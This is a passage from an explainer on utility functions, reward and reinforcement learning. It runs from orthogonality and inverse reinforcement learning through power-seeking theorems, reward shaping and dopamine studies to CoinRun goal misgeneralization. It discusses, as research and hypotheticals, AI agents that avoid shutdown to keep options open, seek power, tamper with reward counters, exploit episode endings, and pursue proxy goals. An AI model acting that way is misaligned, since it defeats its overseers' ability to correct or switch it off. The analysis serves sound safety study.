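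Her example of such a change is someone who discovers that their house has more rooms than they thought, connected differently. If they had wanted to live in "the room behind the kitchen", two rooms may now fit that description. De Blanc's method of translating a utility function would choose the translation with the smallest error, but Taylor thinks the choice of how to measure error is more like a preference than something reason can settle. She also rejects the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals, because paperclip maximizers seem possible to her. She therefore calls the relation between intelligence and goals oblique.

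A reader replied that a weaker thesis still holds: an agent of any intelligence could have any coherent utility function, as long as its concepts closely match reality. This seems right, and Taylor grants much of it in her remark about paperclip maximizers. Her objection matters more for which combinations of intelligence and goals we should expect than for which are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI often slide from saying a capable machine could be unfriendly to saying it probably would be.

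*Orthogonality is expensive* gives a practical reason to expect some combinations of intelligence and goals more than others. A system that can pursue any goal equally well is very expensive to build, so builders will often choose something more specialized. For example, a network that maps Go positions straight to good moves can't simply be given the goal of losing, so someone would have to retrain it or build another program around it.

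### How far does behaviour fix the function?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell show that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which they call degeneracy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour.

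Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that a reward function has to meet. If the reward depends only on the current state, the observed policy $\pi$ is optimal when, for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the total discounted reward from state $s'$ onwards under the policy. The condition means the agent could never gain by taking a different action for one step.

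Recall the three states in a ring, where a program can stay or move on at each step. Suppose we watch a program that always travels to state 2 and stays there, and that its discount factor is 0.9. If the states are worth $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, the condition reduces to $u_1 \leq u_2$ and $u_3 \leq 0.1u_1 + 0.9u_2$. Infinitely many functions satisfy it, including these:

| State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Preference if state 2 is closed |
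|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | −40 | State 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | State 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by as much as possible. This excludes the row of zeros, but it may also exclude the true function, since the candidates all fit the observed behavior equally well. We can also narrow the choice by closing state 2 and watching what the program does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that deliberately keep some randomness in their choices. They show that observers can identify the reward function if they see the agent pursue it with two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough.

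These methods assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The pair fits an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function fits any policy when paired with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

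Suppose a beginner at chess captures a piece whenever she can and keeps falling into traps. All of these descriptions fit her play:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Takes the move that looks best for her goal, one move ahead |
| To lose | Takes the move that looks worst for her goal, one move ahead |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Chooses perfectly |
| Nothing | Makes the same moves whatever she wants |

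The descriptions in which she wants to win and to lose are an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite pairs. For any planner $p$, they define its negative by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Watching her play more games doesn't help, because the two descriptions always predict the same move. But a computer that wanted to help her would do very different things depending on which description it accepted.

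Simplicity doesn't single out one description either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Negating both the planner and the reward function adds very little length, so the opposite descriptions are about equally simple. The last two descriptions in the table are close to the shortest possible. Any description that fits her play determines her policy, and a few extra lines of code can turn that policy into either a planner that ignores rewards or a reward for following it.

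The proof assumes that the programming language can express these operations briefly. One could design a language in which the correct description is a single 0, but one would have to know that description beforehand.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a description most people would accept is longer because it has to specify the person's mistakes in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete description of someone's goals and biases would have to account for such differences. It would also have to reflect judgements about what is rational, which vary between people and cultures.

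Orseau and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, were able to use short descriptions to infer goals because they assumed that an agent mostly picks the best action for its goal. This assumption excludes the beginner who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and they compare the need for them with Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They take the fact that people often agree about each other's goals as a sign that people already share many such assumptions. They hope that a machine given a few of these assumptions could infer the rest from behaviour.

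### What a capable agent does with what its function leaves out

Suppose the cleaning robot's utility depends only on how many tiles are dirty and for how long, and a vase stands between it and the last dirty tile. Knocking the vase over would let the robot clean the tile a second sooner than going around it. The vase's condition doesn't itself affect the robot's utility, so the best plan is to knock it over, unless the broken vase would cause some other delay.

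The more capable an agent is, the more ways it has to raise its score slightly by using things its utility function leaves out. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) cites an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Because its goal included only the proof, the machine might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

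An agent may still have practical reasons to preserve something that its utility function leaves out. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce their options. But this protects the vase only when keeping it intact is worth more to the agent than the second it could save by breaking it.

Keeping options open can also mean staying switched on. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate goals, a pattern he calls instrumental convergence. A machine that counts sand and a machine that makes paperclips can both achieve more if they keep existing, even if neither values its existence for its own sake. Critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, replied that people who fear that machines will try to preserve themselves are attributing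 human drives to them. Turner and colleagues asked what follows from the mathematics alone.

A robot is at a junction. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a hallway and can settle in either of two rooms. The robot maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the state it ends up in matters. Six reward functions assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to being off, the first room and the second room. Being off gets the 3 in two of them, so going right is best for the other four.

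The theorem defines "most" by counting all the ways to redistribute any given reward function's rewards among the states. Whenever going left is best, exchanging the rewards for being off and for the first room makes going right best. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so left can never have a majority. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the final states in one direction include a copy of those in the other. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

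They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from $s$. The formula averages over many reward functions and leaves out the reward for starting in $s$, over which the agent has no control. If the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it is off. In the hallway it is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

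The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, an agent that can observe them, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that irregular chance events can destroy the symmetry the theorem needs. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results about power to policies that fall short of the optimum by a limited amount. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which most reward functions favour an action that gives the agent less power, because seeking power would be a detour. They don't prove that an agent that seeks power will take it from people.

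The counting is a more serious limitation, because it gives every redistribution of the rewards equal weight. Designers don't choose reward functions at random, so a result about most reward functions need not hold for most machines that people will build. Turner and colleagues recognize this, but point out that a reward function that avoids harmful power-seeking may still be hard to specify.

The robot at the junction shows one of the difficulties. Its designers might want it to work in the first room until somebody needs to switch it off. If the first room has the highest reward, the robot will avoid being switched off whenever it can. If being off has the highest reward, it will go left immediately. If the rewards are equal, it will be indifferent between the two. To get what they want, the designers would have to make the state include whether somebody has asked the robot to stop.

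## How does a utility function shape what an agent learns to do?

Some agents learn from a utility function through reinforcement, becoming more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. This is the common short account of how a utility function shapes behaviour, but it doesn't apply to every agent. A chess engine that picks its moves by searching ahead uses no reinforcement, and its play doesn't improve with experience.

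### Reward, return and value

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads straight to a reward of 1. The right door leads to an empty passage with a reward of 3 at the far end. Collecting either reward ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

A reward is a number that arrives at a single step. The return adds up the rewards of an episode, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks the later ones:

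$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the left door gives a return of 1 and the right door gives 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value function as giving the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy. The Q-function gives the return it can expect if it first takes a certain action in that state and then follows the policy. For example, a robot earns a reward of 0 for entering a passage, but the passage has a value of 3 if the robot always walks on to the end. If the robot gives up half the time and leaves with nothing, the value is 1.5.

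Utility differs from reward because it ranks whole outcomes. The return, which is the discounted sum of rewards, can serve as a utility function if somebody cares about that sum itself, but often the reward is only a stand-in for what they care about. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a model of evolution that separates utility from reward. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but an animal deciding what to eat can't observe how many it will leave. It learns from rewards it can observe, such as the taste of food. The best reward function is the one whose owners leave the most descendants, even if it doesn't reward having descendants.

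### Planning and reinforcement

A planner needs a model of the hall. It computes 2.7 for the right door and 1 for the left, and goes right on its first visit. AIXI is a planner too, although people often call it a reinforcement learning agent because it maximizes reward.

A robot without a model has to try the doors. In Q-learning, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After taking the action, receiving a reward $r$ and reaching a new state $s'$, it adjusts the estimate:

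$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the robot now expects and what it expected before. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Here $\alpha$ is 0.5, and all estimates start at 0.

| Episode | Door | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Estimate for walking on |
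|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Right | 0.5 | 0.675 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Right | 0.5 | 1.35 | 2.625 |

In episode 2 the robot finds the reward of 3, but its estimate for the right door stays at 0 because its estimate for the passage was still 0 when it went through the door. In episode 3 the door leads to a passage with an estimate of 1.5, so the update is 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 0) = 0.675. From then on the robot prefers the right door, and with more visits its estimate approaches 2.7. The robot has to explore to learn this, because if it always took the door with the higher estimate, it would have gone left forever after episode 1.

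Sotala compares this backward spread of value to how fears spread. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation where a friend might suggest one.

Policy-gradient methods can do without estimates and adjust the policy directly. Let the robot go right with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a number it can change. After each episode it makes the update

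$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the door it took. The derivative is $1 - p$ for the right door and $-p$ for the left. Start at $\theta = 0$, so that $p = 0.5$, with a learning rate of 0.2. If the robot goes right, $\theta$ rises by 0.2 × 2.7 × 0.5 = 0.27, and the probability of going right next time becomes 0.57. If it goes left, $\theta$ falls by 0.1 and the probability becomes 0.475.

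So visiting the worse door makes the robot more likely to choose it again. The robot still learns, because a visit to the right door has a larger effect. The average change is +0.085, and after about 40 updates of average size the robot goes right nine times in ten.

Programmers often subtract a baseline from the return, such as 1.85, the average of 1 and 2.7. Going left then counts as −0.85, which makes the robot less likely to go left again. Going through either door now raises $\theta$ by 0.085, so the average change is the same as without the baseline. Whether the reward of 1 "reinforces" going left depends on the baseline the programmer chose, but that baseline doesn't affect which door the robot comes to prefer.

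The two routes from scores to behaviour can lead an agent to act differently when the world changes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a test in which psychologists move the water in a maze and see whether a rat, with minimal training, stops going to the old place. If it does, they take this as evidence that the rat has a goal and not just a habit. Suppose somebody empties the far end of the passage after our robot's estimates have settled at 1, 2.7 and 3. A planner that learns of this goes left at once. The Q-learner makes four unrewarded trips before its estimate for the right door drops to 0.84, below the 1 for the left. Many real systems combine both methods, for instance by searching ahead with a scoring function that they learned through reinforcement.

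### Changing the rewards without changing the goal

Subtracting 6 from every utility in the ice-cream example didn't change the agent's choices, because every option lost exactly 6. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the hall does change the robot's best choice, because the right door takes two steps and the subtraction applies at each one. The left door's return falls from 1 to −1, while the right door's falls from 2.7 to −2 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1, so the robot should now go left.

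In general, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds

$$c\,\frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

to the return of an episode with $T$ steps. If all episodes have the same length, or none of them ever ends, every policy gains the same amount and nothing changes. If the agent can influence the length, a positive constant encourages it to dawdle and a negative one to finish. A designer who charges a robot for every step to make it hurry may find that it throws itself down the stairs, if the fall ends the episode.

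*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a reward function represents an agent's preferences, its zero is fixed, unlike a utility function's, because a history with no steps must score 0. Its unit is still arbitrary.

Designers still have good reasons to alter rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish rewards that define the task from "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Adding rewards to help the agent learn can spoil the task. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1.8 for entering the passage, and the robot can step back into the hall. Collecting the bonus and then the reward at the far end is worth 1.8 + 2.7 = 4.5, but going in and out forever is worth about 9.5.

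Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus is safe. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with 0 for the end of the episode, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode these terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

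"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that a designer can add a certain kind of bonus to an agent's rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a number, and the bonus for a move is the new state's number, discounted, minus the old state's. Over a whole run, these bonuses add up to an amount that depends only on where the agent started, so they shift every policy's return equally. The paper also proves that any other bonus based on moves between states will change the best policy in some environment.

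If the passage has a potential of 2 and the hall 0, entering the passage earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and walking on earns 3 − 2 = 1, so the discounted return is still 2.7. Stepping back into the hall earns −2, which after discounting exactly cancels the bonus for entering. But the Q-learner learns faster, because its estimate for the right door is 0.9 after a single visit, already above the 0.5 for the left.

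### Can rewards express every utility function?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which conditions an agent's preferences must meet for this to hold.

If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough. They guarantee a utility function $u$ on histories, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises $u$. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history, even for Dewey's trivial function.

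Such rewards are hard to learn from, however. With ten possible combinations of observation and action, there are $10^{20}$ histories of 20 steps, and an agent will hardly ever see the same one twice. Most methods therefore use Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. For these, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for a step $t$ followed by the history $A$. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

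$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\left[u(A) - u(B)\right],$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. An earlier event may shrink the difference between two futures, or wipe it out, but it may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

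Someone who wants jam after eating peanut butter, and peanut butter after eating jam, breaks the fifth axiom, because the formula would require jam to have a higher utility than peanut butter in the first case and a lower one in the second.

The theorem also depends on how one compares policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it has produced so far are at least as good as the other's. There are other ways to handle endless histories.

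### Always go the same way

Abel and colleagues had earlier found tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if all of those policies are optimal and all others score lower. In their simplest example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable.

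A robot on a two-by-two grid can move left, right, up or down, and stays put if it walks into a wall. It has $4^4 = 256$ fixed policies, four of which move in the same direction from every square. If a reward function makes those four the best from every square, then every move is a best action in every square. A policy that takes only best actions is itself a best policy, so all 256 policies tie, including those that zigzag. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) generalizes this to any Markov reward, for which the optimal policies are all those that choose, in each state, from a fixed set of best actions for that state.

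Abel and colleagues judge policies from a single starting square, which gives the designer more freedom. If the robot starts at the bottom left, a reward function can make going up from the bottom right square a mistake while still allowing the robot to go up from the start. But no reward function can express the task as defined, because a robot that always goes right never visits the top left square and so scores the same whatever it would have done there. This seems a poor reason to fault rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, since policies that differ only in a square the robot never visits produce identical histories.

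A smaller example avoids the problem. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and each room has a red button and a blue one. It should press red in one room and blue in the other, but it doesn't matter which color it presses in which room. In the starting room, red earns $a$ and blue earns $b$. In the other room, red earns $c$ and blue earns $d$. Leaving out a factor that all the policies share, the two good policies score $a + \gamma d$ and $b + \gamma c$. The two bad ones, always red and always blue, score $a + \gamma c$ and $b + \gamma d$. The good policies' scores have the same sum as the bad policies' scores, so the good policies can't both beat the bad ones.

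Adding memory to the state solves this. If the state includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour is enough. The robot on the grid needs to remember its last direction. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to find the smallest such memory for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any further step. The resulting memory may be far smaller than the full history.

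Tasks that need extra memory are not rare. In small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed with a Markov reward. This happened more often when the policies in a set were less alike. Their algorithm quickly finds a suitable reward function if one exists, and reports when none does. The designer must know the environment, though, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments but need a different reward function in each.

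Attitudes to risk can also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it strongly dislikes variation in its total, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so it needs to remember the first reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running record of past rewards, called the stock, to the state. An agent can then maximize the expected utility of its return $G$, using a utility function such as $-(G - 1)^2$, which is highest when the total is exactly 1. One agent in the paper, trained on the video game Pong, could aim for various final scores on request.

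### Goals with no utility function to express

Some goals can't be expressed as rewards, even with unlimited memory, because they violate a von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom and so have no ordinary utility function. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study an agent for which any chance of a disaster, however small, outweighs everything else, which violates the continuity axiom. If the disaster scores −1,000,000, a one-in-ten-million chance of it lowers expected reward by only 0.1, and an agent that maximizes expected reward will accept that chance for a gain of 1. A larger penalty would only reduce the chance of disaster the agent accepts, not eliminate it.

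Shakerinava and colleagues use a reward made of two numbers, one for safety and one for ordinary reward. The agent compares policies by safety first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. The researchers prove that such rewards suffice, under an axiom that past events don't alter later preferences. But exact ties may be rare outside small examples. If two routes differ in risk by one part in a trillion, the agent takes the safer one even if the other would save a day's work, which the designers may not want.

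Pooling people's preferences can break transitivity. Suppose one person ranks three chatbot answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A common method of learning rewards from comparisons sets the difference between two rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Each difference here should therefore be $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which adds up to about 2.08 around the cycle. But the differences between any three rewards must add up to 0 around a cycle, so no rewards can match all three comparisons. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, which predicts an even split in every comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) finds that representing answers in finer detail lets a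 model capture more of the real differences between them but also exposes cycles that no single reward can fit.

Critics have asked whether people's purposes satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis rules out goals that are incomparable, as justice and mercy may be. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that an animal's drives work as minimum requirements, since its temperature or blood sugar has lethal limits, and that no single reward maximized in expectation can represent them. As stated, this is too strong, because a utility of 1 for staying within every limit and 0 for crossing any of them is an ordinary utility function, and maximizing its expectation maximizes the animal's chance of survival. The objection has more force for an animal that is satisfied with any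 chance of survival above, say, 95% and doesn't care whether it is 96% or 99%, because those preferences don't follow the expectation of any utility function on the outcomes.

### Dopamine and utility

Animals also learn by reinforcement, and studying their brains can show what kind of score the learning uses. Schultz (2024) explains in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* that dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than the animal predicted, less when it is worse, and at their usual rate when it is as predicted. Their firing therefore behaves much like the prediction error in the Q-learning update.

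The reward in that error might be a physical amount, such as millilitres of juice, or the juice's utility to the animal. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, tested which with two monkeys. They first measured each monkey's utility function from its choices, much as the traveller's choices fixed the utility of Bangkok. They set the utility of 0.1 ml of juice at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and a gamble with equal chances of those two amounts, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. They used further gambles, with 0.76 ml as one of the prizes, to measure the rest of the curve.

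Both monkeys' curves were S-shaped. They steepened at first, rose in a nearly straight line through the middle amounts, then flattened. The monkeys took risks for small amounts and avoided them for large ones. The curves also predicted the monkeys' choices in 12 gambles that the experimenters hadn't used to draw them.

The experimenters then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the results of three 50/50 gambles without making any choices. In each gamble, the larger prize exceeded the average by 0.15 ml, so a neuron that tracked volume would respond equally to the larger prize in all three.

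| Possible amounts | Surprise when the larger arrives | Slope of the utility curve | Size of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.15 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The neurons' response, measured relative to their baseline activity, was about twice as large where the utility curve was steep. An extra drop of juice adds the most utility there, and economists call this added utility marginal utility. The pattern was also statistically significant in 27 of the neurons when each was analyzed individually.

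When results were disappointing, the neurons' responses as a group showed no significant relation to utility. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because the neurons fire slowly even at rest, which leaves little room for a decrease. The evidence that dopamine follows utility is therefore much stronger for good surprises than for bad ones.

Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, later trained monkeys to bid for juice under rules that made it best to bid what the juice was worth to them (*Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*). The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids.

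These recordings show what the signal follows, but not that it causes learning. Schultz reviews experiments that test whether it does. Monkeys and rodents repeat actions when experimenters excite their dopamine neurons afterward, and rodents avoid places where experimenters inhibit those neurons. It is less clear whether the brain has a single reward signal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites findings that different dopamine neurons respond to errors about different features of the world. A group of neurons could follow utility on average even if many of the neurons in it don't.

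Reinforcement doesn't account for everything animals want, either. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste. Sotala cites an experiment in which salt-deprived rats began to want it before they had tasted it while deprived. Their earlier tastings could only have taught them to avoid it, so they must have worked out its new value from what their bodies needed, as a planner would.

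## Does a trained agent end up with the utility function it was trained on?

A simple, natural view is that training copies the designers' utility function into the agent, because a learner that earns reward in high-utility states comes to steer towards those states. For example, if designers reward a robot whenever the floor is clean, and after long training it reliably cleans floors, then on this view the robot now wants clean floors.

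### When the simple view holds

The view holds if training covers every situation the agent will ever meet and continues until no other policy could get more reward. The agent then does what a maximizer of the reward function would do in all of those situations. The Q-learner in the hall with two doors comes close to this, because it has only a few choices to learn about and its estimates are right for all of them after enough visits.

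Even then, the reward function is only one of many functions that fit the behaviour, and the agent may not contain any of them. But an observer who describes the agent as maximizing the reward will never make a wrong prediction.

Real training rarely meets either condition. A cleaning robot can't practise on every floor in the world, so what it does on an unfamiliar floor depends on what it happened to learn from the familiar ones.

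### Reward as selection

In the policy-gradient method, the return is a multiplier in the update that follows each episode. The robot in the hall doesn't need to perceive or predict this number. The update makes the robot more likely to repeat what it did, and many different dispositions could have led it to do the same thing.

Suppose the right door, the better one, is green throughout training, and the left door is grey. Let the robot's tendency to go right be

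$$\theta = w_1 + 2w_2c,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the green door is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The weight $w_1$ stands for "go right" and $w_2$ for "go to the green door". The 2 means that the robot's camera registers colour more strongly than position. Both weights start at 0. Since $c$ is always 1 in training, every update changes $w_2$ by twice as much as $w_1$. By the time the robot goes right nine times in ten, $\theta$ is about 2.2, with $w_1$ at 0.44 and $w_2$ at 0.88.

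Now somebody swaps the paint but leaves the rewards where they were. The robot's tendency becomes 0.44 − 1.76 = −1.32, and it goes left, to the green door and the smaller reward, 79% of the time. It favours green over right because of how its camera and policy worked, since no reward in training favoured one over the other.

Alex Turner's well-known essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever computations led up to it, and that the agent need not seek reward. If a robot never tampered with its reward counter in training, no update strengthened that action, so the robot may leave the counter alone even if it knows how to reprogram it. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker does use the delusion box, because its utility is defined as its reward and it plans how to maximize it. Levine cites Turner's essay to support the claim that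 agents often don't adopt their training reward as their own utility function, especially when they work in a different environment from the one they trained in.

Some agents aim at reward because their designers built them to. Examples include AIXI and any planner that predicts the reward from each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. An agent that learns only through training updates may also come to pursue reward. If training is so varied that every substitute for reward sometimes fails, the updates favour the dispositions that track reward most closely, because those earn the most. A capable system that understood how its trainers scored it could track reward very closely by aiming at the score itself.

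The second reply works only if the substitutes fail during training. If the better door is always green and always on the right, training in a thousand halls of different shapes won't distinguish an agent that seeks green doors from one that goes right. Whether an agent pursues its reward therefore depends on its design and the details of its training. Levine notes that a theory for predicting the result from the training would be an important advance.

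*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced terms for part of this problem. The base objective is the one that the training process uses to score a system. The trained system may itself search for plans that do well by an objective it represents internally, which the paper calls the mesa-objective. A chess program trained only on wins and losses might learn to search for positions in which it has more pieces. But a trained system may have no mesa-objective. It may instead have earned a high reward in training through learned reflexes, like those of Alexander's blue-minimizing robot, without any search.

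### CoinRun

An early demonstration used a video game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it from the image on the screen. A program generated many different levels, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorizing a route, but the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level. Taking the coin ended the episode and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available.

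The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The networks still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than the reward. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

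Counting the coins an agent collects can hide the problem, because a character running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it had even partly learned to want the coin. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

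Langosco and colleagues found other substitutes for the intended goal in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, much as our robot follows the green paint.
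- In a game where keys open chests and only chests earn rewards, training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

The substitutes had to correlate with the reward in training, and Langosco and colleagues expect that they also tend to be easier to learn. A substitute may depend on simpler features. For example, "right" is simpler than "wherever the coin is". It may also give more frequent guidance, as keys do when every chest requires one.

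Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the networks much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the test levels. In the maze, however, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. These results support the reply that varied training can favour the real reward over its substitutes, but they depend on the experimenters knowing to vary position.

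The 2023 paper tried to correct the agent after training. Its agent kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

The CoinRun networks may have acquired a different utility function, one that gives points for being further right. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, so the behaviour has to fit a goal better than it fits a fixed rule. They calculated both sides of that comparison only for a small grid world. For CoinRun, they proposed "move right" as the likely goal and tested it against an alternative, running to a tall wall, which did worse. But a fixed rule of pressing the right-hand button and jumping at obstacles might explain much of their play.

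The agent's two parts had learned different substitutes for the training reward. The actor, which chose the moves, had learned to go in a particular direction, while the critic, which estimated future reward, had learned to value a location. So the experiment gives strong evidence that an agent can train successfully on one reward function and then fail to act on it outside the training environment, but weaker evidence that the agent has some other utility function instead.

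### What language models say they prefer

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people like. They don't normally train it on a utility function that covers giant pandas, tax policy and the lives of people in different countries. If it has preferences among these, they are by-products of its training.

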